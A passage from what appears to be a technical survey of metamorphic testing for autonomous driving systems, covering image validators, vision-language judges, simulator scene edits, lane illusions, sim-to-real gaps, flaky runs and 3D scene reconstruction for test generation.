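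The VAE error barely correlated with the validity labels, at 0.02 on the power lines and −0.09 on the public images. On the power lines, VIF reached 0.70 and a comparison of network features reached 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues suspect that the VAE's design did not suit the dataset. Another likely cause is that the VAE processes only the altered image, so it can detect strange textures but not the disappearance of an insulator.

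Metrics that compare an image with its source, like SSIM, give even realistic heavy snow a poor score. If most of the heavily altered images in the labeled sample are invalid, the classifier may reject the few valid ones with enough confidence that no person reviews them.

### Vision-language models as judges

A metamorphic test needs a validator that also checks whether the expected output still holds. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) includes one for models that answer questions about images. The tool alters the image, the text or both, and treats an answer that no longer matches the reference as a candidate failure. A different vision-language model then checks each candidate in two steps. It first compares the altered input with the original and decides whether the original answer still holds, the answer has changed, or the input is meaningless. It does not receive the tested model's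 output at this stage, so that output cannot influence the decision. It then decides whether the output is wrong.

The judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 candidates, or 81.7 percent. In another 14.8 percent, the correct answer had changed, so the relation no longer applied. Only 2.1 percent were invalid inputs or cases the judge left undecided. A filter that checked validity alone would have missed most of the false reports. The judge confirmed a smaller share of candidates when the tool altered both the image and the text (75 to 83 percent) than when it altered only the image (86 to 92 percent), because two changes that are harmless separately can change the answer together.

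Duan and colleagues had people check samples of the confirmed failures, and these reviewers agreed with the judge in 88.8 to 94.6 percent of cases, so between 5 and 11 percent of the confirmed failures were probably still false. This figure does not count the genuine failures that the judge rejected.

How far a tester can trust such a judge depends on the model and the question. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four models on the same 2,400 human-labeled cases about generated images, and the models' agreement with people (kappa) ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports 0.79, from a single run, for a model that checks whether synthetic images match their descriptions. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), five older models' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.43 to 0.56, compared with 0.91 between two groups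 of people. Even narrow questions can be hard for a judge. When *VisionQ* (2026) asked which of two or more computer vision results was better on a named criterion, special training raised a judge's accuracy only from 50.4 to 61.0 percent.

Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), the scores of two models that filtered generated images correlated with each other at 0.88, but their average correlated with a human evaluator's scores at only 0.72.

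For synthetic weather, the most relevant evidence comes from *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, which tested a three-model jury on real photographs as well as synthetic images. The jury accepted all the real night photographs and 99.2 percent of those taken in fog, but only 93.3 percent of those in rain and 91.7 percent of those in snow. Some of the rejected photographs may show rain or snow too light to notice. The jury accepted 92.5 percent of the best image editors' snow images, slightly more than for real snow, possibly because the editors paint more obvious snow. A filter that accepts obvious weather more readily would leave a tester with too few images of light snow.

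The three judges also applied very different standards. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4 percent of the real photographs but only 43.8 percent of the edited ones, while the other two accepted 72 and 76 percent of the edited ones. The researchers had no human ratings to show which judge was right, and they advise using the scores only to rank editing methods. The judges rejected images made with simple weather filters from an image library almost entirely because they looked fake. For two of the generative editors, however, between two thirds and three quarters of the rejections were only about changed scene content. As generated weather becomes more convincing, checking the content becomes more important for a validator than checking realism.

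### The cost of a wrongful rejection

A filter that accepts an invalid image can create a false failure report, which wastes a developer's time. It can also hide a hazard by rejecting a valid image, and nobody will notice because the filter discards the image before anyone sees the failure.

Baresi and colleagues consider accepting an invalid image a more serious error than rejecting a valid one, since the generator can make another image. This is true if the rejections are random, but if a validator always rejects images with thick dust, generating more images will not produce any tests in that condition.

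A tester can state the trade-off as a rule. Let p be the probability that an image is invalid, c_f the cost of a false report and c_h the cost of losing a valid test. Rejecting the image is worthwhile if

p > c_h / (c_h + c_f).

If losing a valid test is 20 times as bad as a false report, the tester should reject an image only when it is at least 95 percent likely to be invalid. In Baresi and colleagues' work, 56 percent of the rejected pairs were invalid, so on average those rejections are worthwhile only if losing a valid test is less than 1.25 times as bad as a false report.

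How readily a filter should discard doubtful inputs depends on the purpose of the test. *DatBench* (2026), which cleans up benchmarks for vision-language models, has a judge examine questions that every leading model got wrong and instructs it to discard a question when in doubt. A benchmark that compares models still works if it loses some hard questions, but in a safety test, the inputs that every system gets wrong deserve the most attention.

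Testers can reduce the risk of discarding valid images by running the validator on real photographs from each condition in the operational design domain before using it. The program that Zhang and colleagues built for DeepRoad rejected every real rainy photograph, so as a filter it would have removed rain from the tests. Testers would miss this if they checked only overall accuracy and most of the images showed dry roads.

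It also makes sense to have people review the failures that a validator rejects. Failures can be less likely than other images to be valid. In *DILLEMA*, nearly all the images in a random sample had kept their label, but people judged only 82.7 percent of the images the classifier got wrong to be valid.

In the earlier example, 1,000 follow-up inputs produced 30 false reports and 19 true ones. A validator with the error rates of Baresi and colleagues' check, which accepts 13 percent of invalid images and rejects 25 percent of valid ones, would keep about 4 false reports and 14 true ones, and discard 26 false reports and 5 true ones. A person could review the 31 discarded reports in a few minutes and recover the 5 true ones. More true reports would be lost if the validator tended to reject the valid images that the network gets wrong, which is likely when both were trained on the same sunny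 photographs. If the validator rejects every image of some condition in the ODD, the tester should record that condition as untested, not as passed.

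## Changing the scene in a driving simulator

In a driving simulator, a tester can change the scene instead of a finished picture. The simulator stores everything in its virtual world, including vehicles, people, the sun's position, fog density and road grip. When the tester changes one of these, the simulator calculates what every camera and laser scanner on the car would record.

Some of these changes have no counterpart in image editing. Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road can change the right way to drive. A simulator can change the road's grip as well as its appearance. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 12 meters on typical dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.8) and about 33 meters on typical packed snow (0.3). The tester can then check whether the car leaves enough room to stop, instead of assuming that it should drive as it does on a dry road.

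### Adding a pedestrian to the sidewalk

Suppose a car in a simulator drives along a street, and the tester adds a woman 1.8 meters tall on the sidewalk, 30 meters ahead and 1 meter from the curb. If the sun is behind her as seen from the road, 30 degrees above the horizon, she casts a shadow 3.1 meters long, and about 2 meters of it fall on the road. She hides part of a shop behind her, and a parked van may hide part of her. Someone who pastes a figure into a photograph has to get her size, her shadow and these overlaps right separately.

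The laser scan changes too. If the scanner sends a pulse every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every 0.4 degrees vertically, the pulses are about 10 by 21 centimeters apart at 30 meters. A figure half a meter wide returns roughly 40 echoes at that distance, and about four times as many at 15 meters. These pulses no longer reach the wall behind the figure, so the wall's points there disappear from the scan.

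At 20 frames per second, the car moves half a meter between frames, and the woman appears larger by the right amount in each one. She also keeps the same coat, which an editor that repaints every frame separately cannot guarantee. The simulator stores her exact position, so the tester knows where an object detector should report a new pedestrian. It can also calculate how much of her the van hides, which the tester can use to decide from which frame it is fair to expect a detection.

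### Relations over a whole drive

In a closed-loop test, the images from the two runs soon stop matching. Once the car brakes for the woman, its camera is no longer where it was at the same moment in the source run. The tester therefore has to compare whole runs, for example by speed, path or whether they ended in a collision.

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, give a formula for a relation that requires the speed to stay the same:

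D = (1/|M|) Σ (|t_s − t_q| − φ).

Here M is the set of matched points in the two runs, t_s and t_q are the speeds at a matched pair of points, and φ is the tolerance. A positive D is a violation. If the car drives at 10, 10 and 10 meters per second in the source run and at 10, 9 and 7 in the follow-up, and φ is 0.5, then D is 0.83.

The result depends on how the tester matches the points. A car that waits two seconds for a pedestrian and then takes the next bend exactly as before will turn the wheel two seconds later. The tester would find a large difference in steering when matching by time but none when matching by position. The average can also hide a short, dangerous deviation. Driving 6 meters per second too fast for one second of a one-minute run adds only 0.1 to the average difference, which is within the tolerance of 0.5.

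Some changes should alter the path by a predictable amount. For their robot arms, Valle and colleagues required that

α·‖Δp‖ ≤ d ≤ β·‖Δp‖,

where ‖Δp‖ is how far the target object moved and d is the distance between the two paths. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, moving the object by 20 centimeters should shift the path by 10 to 30 centimeters. An arm that ignores the move violates the relation, and so does one that overreacts. A driving tester could use the same form for a parked car that sticks out further into the lane.

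A relation about collisions has to leave out collisions that nobody could avoid. If a child steps out 8 meters ahead of a car driving at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes at once. Unless there is room to swerve, the crash does not show a fault.

Even with full control over the scene, a tester can specify the wrong expected output. Yousefizadeh and colleagues took 11 relations from earlier studies. Five require the car to slow down, for instance when night falls or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The other six require the steering to stay the same while the car avoids an obstacle, and one of these enlarges the obstacle. A larger obstacle can require a wider swerve, so a car that drives correctly could violate that relation.

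### Searching for scenarios that could happen

Lindvall and colleagues carried out an early study of this kind with simulated drones. According to Yousefizadeh and colleagues, the study used a program that generated tests by varying the geometry and the environment, and these tests exposed collisions, unstable flight and perception failures. A geometric relation might rotate the whole landscape by 90 degrees, along with the drone's start and goal, and require the flight path to rotate with it.

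Yousefizadeh and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test InterFuser, the system that ran red lights in Baresi and colleagues' repainted scenes. They compared the original version with one they had retrained, looking for cases in which one version violated a relation much more than the other. Their program evolves two populations, one of source scenarios and one of changes to apply to them, and tries them in combination. In one case it put a pedestrian on a crosswalk and changed clear weather to rain. The original version slowed down and stopped, while the retrained one kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. Since the original version stopped, the simulated pedestrian was visible enough to react to, which removes one doubt about the retrained version's failure.

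A search that can place objects anywhere will produce impossible scenes. Yousefizadeh and colleagues kept every attribute, such as a vehicle's speed, within a preset range. If two objects overlapped, CARLA ended the run immediately and the program discarded the scene. Random search and a standard genetic algorithm produced more of these discarded scenes, which is one reason they took about 8.9 hours per search instead of 7.4.

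These checks exclude impossible scenes but not implausible ones, such as a truck parked across two lanes of an empty road. To discourage those, Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded about 800 moments from InterFuser's ordinary drives, in four towns and eight kinds of weather. The search then penalizes scenarios that are unlike all of them. If the distance to the nearest recorded moment exceeds a threshold θ, the program divides the scenario's score by

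exp(6.66·(distance − θ)).

Exceeding the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves the score, and exceeding it by 0.5 divides the score by 28.

This constraint has two weaknesses. First, it uses the smaller of two distances, one for the source scenario and one for the follow-up, so an ordinary source scenario prevents the penalty however strange the follow-up is, even though the follow-up is the one whose realism is in doubt. Second, the recorded drives took place in CARLA, so a scenario can resemble them and still be unlike real traffic. DoFuzz, a test generator that Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe, instead uses vehicle paths learned from real driving data.

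They also tried starting the search from the recorded moments instead of from random scenarios:

| Search | Average distance from recorded moments | Change in number of distinct cases | Average difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, no penalty | 2.94 | – | 1.41 |
| Random start, penalty | 2.73 | −4% | 1.35 |
| Recorded start, no penalty | 1.89 | −21% | 1.20 |
| Recorded start, penalty | 1.55 | −34% | 0.91 |

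The penalty alone hardly changed the scenarios, while the starting point made a large difference. Using both brought the scenarios closest to ordinary driving, but the search then found a third fewer cases, and those it found were a third less severe. Of the drops in severity, only this one was statistically significant. The figures do not show whether the lost cases were absurd scenes or rare dangers. A car should handle some rare scenes, so a tester might use the realistic search to check an update and the free search to look for hazards, with a person reviewing what the free search finds.

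### Lane illusions in LanEvil++

LanEvil++, the collection of misleading road scenes by Zhang and colleagues at Beihang University, changes one thing at a time. The team built 94 scenes in CARLA with 14 kinds of illusion:

- Road damage: cracks, repaired strips, tire marks and guard rails.
- Traffic that covers the markings: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles.
- Shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and wires.
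- Reflections of the sun, streetlights and vehicles.

To make a shadow, the team changes the angle and brightness of the light, and the simulator computes where the shadow falls. Light that passes between the bars of a railing, for example, makes bright lines on the road that look much like lane markings. Each illusion has five levels of severity, and each type comes with an unaltered scene for comparison. To choose the illusions, the team consulted American and British crash records that list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents. These records are better evidence that the conditions occur than a judgement that the pictures look natural.

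A shadow does not move the lane, so the expected output stays the same. Whether it stays the same is less certain for traffic, because a parked car can hide a marking completely. Across seven lane detectors trained on clean simulator images, the illusions lowered the F1 score by 10.5 points on average. The loss was 6.9 points at the mildest level and 33.9 at the strongest.

Detectors trained on real photographs lost far more points on these images, partly because they had not been trained on images from the simulator. Zhang and colleagues further trained the detector trained on TuSimple photographs, using LanEvil++ images without illusions. Its score on the LanEvil++ test images rose from 48.3 to 62.9, while its score on real photographs fell by only 1.4 points. At least 14 points of its original loss therefore had little to do with the illusions.

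After training on simulated images and then on just 100 real ones, the detector closed between half and three quarters of the gap to detectors trained fully on each of the three real collections.

The team also let complete systems drive through eight of the scenes. They counted an illusion as successful if the car moved more than 0.285 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds. For LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model, the rate of such deviations was 77.5 percent with illusions and 11.25 percent without. A tester who ran only the altered scenes would have blamed the illusions for deviations that also occur on a clean road.

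Finally, they rebuilt four of the routes on a tabletop, using lamps to create shadows and textured patches to represent damage. A small robot car using one of the lane detectors completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. Such illusions can therefore also mislead a physical vehicle, although a lamp above a table differs from low sun on a highway.

### The same test in simulation and on a physical car

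A simulated scene can be fully consistent and still look unlike a real one. Running the same test in simulation and in the real world is the most direct way to find out whether this matters. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, did this with a 1/16-scale car on an 11-meter track and a simulated copy of both. They altered the camera images during the drive, not the scene, so their results concern the simulator's general fidelity.

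They used 19 kinds of image corruption at five severities, plus adversarial attacks, on three steering networks. Counting both worlds, this came to 642 one-lap runs. They scored each run from 0 for a completed lap to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first sector. The scores compare as follows:

| Result | Image corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equally severe in both worlds | 165 (58%) | 20 (56%) |
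| Worse in simulation | 44 (15%) | 16 (44%) |
| Worse on the physical car | 76 (27%) | 0 |

How often the physical car confirmed a simulated result is a more useful measure for judging failure reports. Of the 86 corrupted runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 (29 percent) failed on the physical track. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 199 simulated failures (9 percent) did not recur there. Stocco and colleagues found that repeating on the physical track only the half of the successful runs in which the network had been least certain would have caught 21 of the 25 missed failures.

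Similar individual predictions did not reliably mean similar driving. In undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the physical world, but those of the car's position in the lane differed. The physical car corrected its course more often, perhaps because its images were noisier and its wheels responded to commands with a delay.

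These results favor simulation in one respect, because Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each world, so no network had to drive on images from a world it had never seen. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, by contrast, the steering network was trained only on real images. It drove a small car around two obstacles, as did a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path.

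The researchers also tried two mixtures of the real and the simulated. In one, the physical car drove while receiving only simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The number of failed runs was:

| Test | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights, either system | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
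| Obstacles at a bend, steering network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles at a bend, modular system | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, steering network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The first three rows amount to a metamorphic test in which the obstacles move from the straights to a bend and the car must still complete the lap. In full simulation, the steering network violates this relation in every run and the modular system never does. On the real track, the steering network never violates it, but the modular system does in half of its runs. A developer who trusted the simulator would have spent time on the steering network and released the modular system, which is the faulty one. The samples are small, but results of five out of five against none out of five are unlikely to be due to chance.

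Perception was the main cause. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in both worlds, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. Differences in how the two cars moved mattered less, although the simulated car traveled 30 percent too far at the same throttle and turned left too tightly.

Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the number of failures in every row, but the resulting scenes are less consistent than those in the simulator. The program draws virtual objects over the camera image, so a virtual obstacle that should be behind a real one appears in front of it.

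### When identical runs give different results

Running the same simulated test twice can produce different outcomes. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of its driving tests were flaky in this way, depending on the definition of failure, and discarded them. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) adds that the causes are generally unknown and hard to control.

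*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists some reasons that runs of the same test can differ: programs that run at the same time, fluctuations in how long a neural network takes to compute, and delays in passing messages. In a closed loop, such differences can grow. If a steering command arrives 20 milliseconds late, the car is in a slightly different place when it takes the next image, and the next command differs too.

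This especially affects metamorphic tests, because each verdict depends on two runs. Suppose a car crashes at random in 5 percent of runs, whether or not the tester adds a pedestrian, and the relation requires that if the original run has no crash, the run with the pedestrian has none either. The chance of a false violation is 0.95 · 0.05, or 4.75 percent, so 1,000 pairs of runs would produce about 48 false violations.

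Starting only from successful source runs, as Valle and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because some of those runs succeeded by luck and would fail if repeated unchanged. The tester should therefore repeat both the source run and the follow-up, and attribute the failure to the transformation only if the follow-up fails clearly more often. A few repeats are not always enough. If a follow-up crashes in 30 percent of runs, there is about a one in six chance that five repeats will show no crash.

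Yousefizadeh and colleagues repeated a case only if its violation had exceeded a minimum in the first run. This saves computing time and can correct false violations, but it cannot recover a real violation that happened to fall below the minimum, because that case is never rerun.

Variation between runs also does not prove that the simulator is at fault. *SensoDat* (2024), a collection of simulated driving data, warns that a flaky test does not necessarily reveal a bug in the system, since the test code alone may cause the flakiness. But the physical car with the modular system also failed in only four of its eight identical runs. If the randomness comes from the driving system, for instance from a model that samples its actions, discarding flaky tests would discard evidence of an intermittent fault.

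*Simulator Ensembles* runs each test on several simulators and relies on the failures they agree on, much as Stocco and colleagues had suggested. Agreement makes it less likely that a bug in one simulator caused the failure. It does not help with errors that the simulators share, such as images that are too clean, and requiring it can exclude a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

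## Editing real drives through 3D reconstruction

A game engine gives the tester full control over a scene, but its images can cause errors in a network trained on images of real roads. Reconstruction instead starts from a recorded drive. A program fits a 3D model to the camera images and laser scans. The tester can then change the model, move the camera and render new images that keep the look of the real street.

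### From recorded images to a 3D scene

*NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) represents a scene as a neural radiance field, a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a color c and a density σ, which describes how strongly the point blocks light. The density depends only on the position, so an object keeps the same shape from every angle. The color also depends on the viewing direction, so reflections can change as the camera moves.

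To find a pixel's color, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, takes N samples along it and adds up their colors:

C = Σ Tᵢ·(1 − exp(−σᵢ·δᵢ))·cᵢ, with Tᵢ = exp(−Σ σⱼ·δⱼ), where the second sum runs over the samples j in front of i.

Here δᵢ is the distance from sample i to the next one, 1 − exp(−σᵢ·δᵢ) is the opacity of sample i, and Tᵢ is the share of light from sample i that gets past everything in front of it. Suppose a ray passes through a thin hedge with a density of 3.2 per meter and a brightness of 0.2, and then hits a wall with a brightness of 0.9. If the samples are half a meter apart and one of them falls in the hedge, the hedge is 80 percent opaque, so the pixel's brightness is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.34.

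During training, the program renders the pixels of the recorded photographs and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and real colors. Each scene requires its own network, and training requires the camera's position for every photograph.

The fog equation is a special case of this sum, with fog of constant density β and constant color A in front of a solid surface. A reconstruction also provides the distance to the scene at every pixel, which a single photograph lacks, so a tester could add fog without estimating distances separately.

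Taking many samples along every ray is slow. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with 1 to 5 million small, soft-edged blobs per scene. Each blob has a position, a 3D size and orientation, an opacity, and a color that can vary with the viewing direction. The program projects every blob onto the image, sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. The blending follows the same formula, except that a blob's opacity at a pixel replaces 1 − exp(−σᵢ·δᵢ). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a blob 10 centimeters wide spans 5 pixels at a distance of 20 meters and 10 pixels at 10 meters. The method renders at least 30 high-definition images per second, fast enough for a driving system to react to the images live.

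Both methods assume that nothing in the scene moves. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) handles traffic by modeling the static background and each moving vehicle separately. Each vehicle has its own coordinate system inside a box, and a list of positions gives the box's location at each moment. A tester can remove a vehicle by leaving out its box, or make it swerve by changing the list. *UniSim* also uses a network trained on many vehicles to guess the parts of a vehicle that the recording never showed.

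They render laser scans from the same model, which keeps them consistent with the images. Each pulse's simulated distance is the average distance of the samples along its ray, weighted by how much each contributes. At an edge, this average can be wrong. If half the weight falls on a car at 10 meters and half on a wall at 30, the model places a point at 20 meters, where there is nothing. An object detector that reports an obstacle there is reacting to a flaw in the rendering.

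### Cut-outs pasted into photographs

Before testers had such models, they inserted objects by cutting them out of one photograph and pasting them into another. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* introduced MetaOD, an early tool for this. MetaOD collects cut-outs from 1,000 photographs, discards the smallest 90 percent, and picks one whose pixels resemble objects of the same kind in the target photograph. It then scales the cut-out to the average size of those objects and pastes it near an existing object. The metamorphic relation requires the detector to find the same objects as before, apart from the inserted one. Eight detectors violated it on 38,345 of 292,206 images, or 13.1 percent.

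Scaling an inserted car to the average size of the cars in a photograph ignores perspective. Suppose one car is 10 meters away and 150 pixels tall, and another is 40 meters away and 38 pixels tall. The average is 94 pixels, which is the right height for a car 16 meters away. If the new car is pasted next to the distant one, it is two and a half times as tall as it should be. It also keeps the lighting of its original photograph and casts no shadow on the road.

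MetaOD never lets objects overlap, so it avoids the problem of one hiding another but cannot test a detector on partly hidden cars. Its relation also ignores whether the detector finds the pasted object. This is sensible, because a detector's failure to find an oddly lit cut-out is weak evidence that it would miss a real object. However, the cut-out's visible edges could still disturb the detection of its neighbors. In a trial with a pasted bird, placing it close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random placement.

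### One car in the camera and the laser scan

The problem is harder when a system combines sensors, because an inserted car has to appear in the same place in each sensor's data. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 3D model of a car. It finds the road surface in the laser scan, chooses a position and heading on it, and rejects positions where the car would collide with something. A virtual laser scanner and camera with the same settings as the real ones then record the car. *MultiTest* deletes laser points behind the car, draws nearer objects in front of it, and adjusts the car's color to match the photograph. If the new car covers more than 90 percent of an existing object, the test no longer requires the system to find that object.

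To measure agreement between the sensors, they projected the inserted car's box from the laser scan onto the image and divided its overlap with the car's box in the image by the area the two boxes cover together. A value of 1 means that the boxes match exactly. They also measured how far the images and scans were from real ones, using Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and its counterpart for laser scans:

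| Method | Agreement between sensors | Distance from real images | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tools for camera (MetaOD) and laser | 0.01 | 65.6 | 133.6 |
| Copied car, random position | 0.31 | 106.1 | 148.2 |
| Copied car, position on the road | 0.30 | 107.6 | 115.6 |
| Rendered car, random position | 0.83 | 91.3 | 111.1 |
| Rendered car, position on the road | 0.82 | 86.9 | 88.9 |

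The separate tools produced the images closest to real ones, and yet the car in the image was almost never where the car in the scan was. A metric that looks at one sensor at a time cannot detect this. For a system that combines the two, such a scene is contradictory, and there is no correct answer to compare its output with. (Part of MetaOD's advantage on images comes from inserting only one car. With a single car, Gao and colleagues' method scored 62.5.)

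Agreement isn't sufficient either. Rendered cars in random positions had the highest agreement in the table, even though random placement could put a car on a sidewalk or inside another object.

Unlike MetaOD's relation, Gao and colleagues' relation requires the system to detect the inserted car, so the car must look realistic. Changing the car's color does not add a shadow under it, so a camera network that uses the dark area beneath a car as a cue could miss the inserted car and still detect every real one.

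### One car seen from several vehicles

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* extends insertion to scenes where several vehicles share their laser scans. Its tool, V2XGen, doesn't use cameras, but it has to keep those scans consistent with each other.

Suppose the tested car faces east, a partner vehicle 60 meters ahead faces west, and the tester inserts a third car 40 meters ahead of the tested car and 3 meters to its left. For the partner, the new car is 20 meters ahead and 3 meters to the right. The partner receives about four times as many laser echoes from the new car as the tested car does, and they come from the new car's front rather than its rear. V2XGen converts the new car's position into each vehicle's coordinates and checks that the car is on the road in every scan. It then simulates each scanner and works out which objects block others from each vehicle's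 view. It also requires that more than a tenth of the new car is visible to at least one partner.

Removing a car is harder because the scan contains no points from the area behind it. V2XGen rebuilds the road surface there and simulates the missing scan lines. If the removed car partly hid another vehicle, the tool also replaces that real vehicle with an artificial 3D model of the same size.

The researchers compared V2XGen with tools designed for a single vehicle. A lower value means that the scans are closer to real ones:

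| Edits per scene | V2XGen, first dataset | Single-vehicle tools, first dataset | V2XGen, second dataset | Single-vehicle tools, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186.6 | 199.5 | 24.7 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 204.9 | 239.2 | 45.9 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 232.2 | 281.2 | 65.6 | 79.8 |

V2XGen did better in every row, and 22 participants preferred its scans for all five kinds of edit. But each additional edit moved the scans further from real data.

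The researchers then checked whether unrealistic scans might explain the detection errors. For all six systems tested, detection was significantly worse where the distance from real data was greater. They conclude that there is no evidence that unrealistic changes lower performance, but the result suggests the opposite, because harmful artifacts would produce this pattern. It doesn't prove that artifacts caused the errors, since an edit can also make a scene harder in a legitimate way, for instance by turning a car to an unusual angle.

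Retraining gives better evidence that the scenes are realistic. One of the systems, AttFusion, scored 65.0 on unaltered recordings. After retraining on V2XGen's scenes it scored 74.6, compared with 69.1 after retraining on scenes from an earlier tool that imitates bad weather and poor communication, so the inserted cars must resemble real ones enough to be useful in training.

V2XGen also makes failures easier to interpret by keeping an edited scene only if at least one vehicle, using its own scan alone, detects the changed object. If the combined system then misses the object, the cause is probably how the system merges the scans, not poor rendering. However, this filter discards objects that no single vehicle can detect but that might be detectable from all the scans together, and sharing scans helps most in those cases.

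### Networks on real and reconstructed images

Inserted objects are only part of a rendered scene. In a full reconstruction, every pixel comes from the model, so a network may behave differently before the tester has changed anything. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, measured this with NeuRAD, then the leading reconstruction method for driving data. They reconstructed 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain, held back some of the real photographs, and rendered images from the same camera positions. Three networks detected objects, and a fourth, MapTRv2, drew a map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings:

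| Network | Score on real images | Score on reconstructed images | Relative loss | Agreement of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

The last column is the average of two scores. One uses a network's outputs on the first set of images as the correct answers for the second set, and the other does the reverse. The average shows whether the network makes the same mistakes on both sets.

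These are differences between a photograph and an unedited reconstruction of it. If a tester used the photograph as the source input and a reconstruction with one car removed as the follow-up, FCOS3D would violate the relation in many scenes whichever car the tester removed, so the source input has to be a reconstruction too.

The gap also depends heavily on the network, so a reconstruction that is good enough for testing BEVFormer may be useless for FCOS3D. The mapping network had the smallest gap, probably because NeuRAD reproduces static surroundings better than moving objects. NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars but not walking pedestrians.

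Lindström and colleagues reduced the gap by training the networks further on reconstructed images. FCOS3D's score on such images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its score on real ones fell from 32.2 to 31.2. Retraining is useful only if the developer puts the retrained network in the car, because otherwise the test is run on a different network from the one in the car.

Newer reconstructions may be much closer to real recordings. RealEngine (2025) reports small gaps between the two in planned paths, but this does not show that individual detections agree any better.

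### A shift of one lane

All of these comparisons used camera positions close to the recorded path. When a test lets the system steer, the camera can leave that path and reveal errors that were not visible from it.

Suppose the recorded car drove straight ahead, and the reconstruction places a lane marking at 22 meters when it was really at 20. If the wrong point lies on the same ray, the rendered image is still correct from the recorded position, so training does not correct the error. If the tested car then moves over one lane, or 3.5 meters, and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the marking should shift by 3.5/20 · 1,000 = 175 pixels in the image, but it shifts by 3.5/22 · 1,000 = 159. The 16-pixel difference corresponds to 32 centimeters on the road, which is enough to change the correct steering. After a move of 1 meter, the error would be only 9 centimeters.

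The car photographs the marking repeatedly as it approaches, which narrows down its distance from the car. Yang and colleagues also use the laser scans to fix the geometry, which they consider critical for viewpoints far from the recorded ones.

Some surfaces never appear in the recording. If the recording car followed a truck for the whole drive, its cameras captured only the truck's rear. If the tested car overtakes the truck, the truck's side and front come into view, and the model has to generate them without recorded images. When the cameras captured one side of a vehicle, mirroring that side can fill in the other, which works for most cars but reverses any lettering.

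Lindström and colleagues moved the camera sideways by 1 and 2 meters in a smaller set of scenes, using networks they had already adapted to reconstructed images. The first three columns show agreement with the detections on real images, corrected for the shift, and the last shows the mapping score:

| Camera position | BEVFormer | PETR | FCOS3D | MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the recorded path | 77.4 | 71.3 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
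| 1 meter to the side | 68.3 | 63.5 | 42.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 meters to the side | 59.5 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 39.6 |

A shift of 2 meters is little more than half a lane, and MapTRv2 had already lost a third of its score.

Some of this loss comes from the sideways shift itself rather than the renderer. The shift can hide objects that were visible before, and it creates views that are rare in the training data. In one image shifted 2 meters to the left, the road's edge should have run underneath the car, but MapTRv2 still placed the car inside the road, probably because its training data included few cars straddling the edge.

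Rotating the camera separates the two causes somewhat better, because Lindström and colleagues saw no obvious damage in the renderings. On streets outside its training data, MapTRv2's score fell from 24.6 to 11.4 when they turned the camera by 30 degrees. After training with rotated views, it fell only from 25.5 to 18.4, so about half of the loss came from something the network could learn. Its score on real images also rose, from 26.6 to 27.5, which suggests that it learned more than the renderer's quirks.

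### Crash tests in reconstructed streets

The loss of quality matters most in tests where the car has to swerve. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) builds such tests from 14 recorded drives, modeled on the crash-avoidance tests of the European safety program Euro NCAP. It takes a vehicle from the recording and puts it on a collision course, so that the two crash after about 4 seconds unless the tested car reacts. The vehicle stands in the lane, comes towards the car or crosses from the side. The tests use only vehicles that the cameras recorded up close and from suitable angles, and they leave out pedestrians because the renderer handles only rigid objects.

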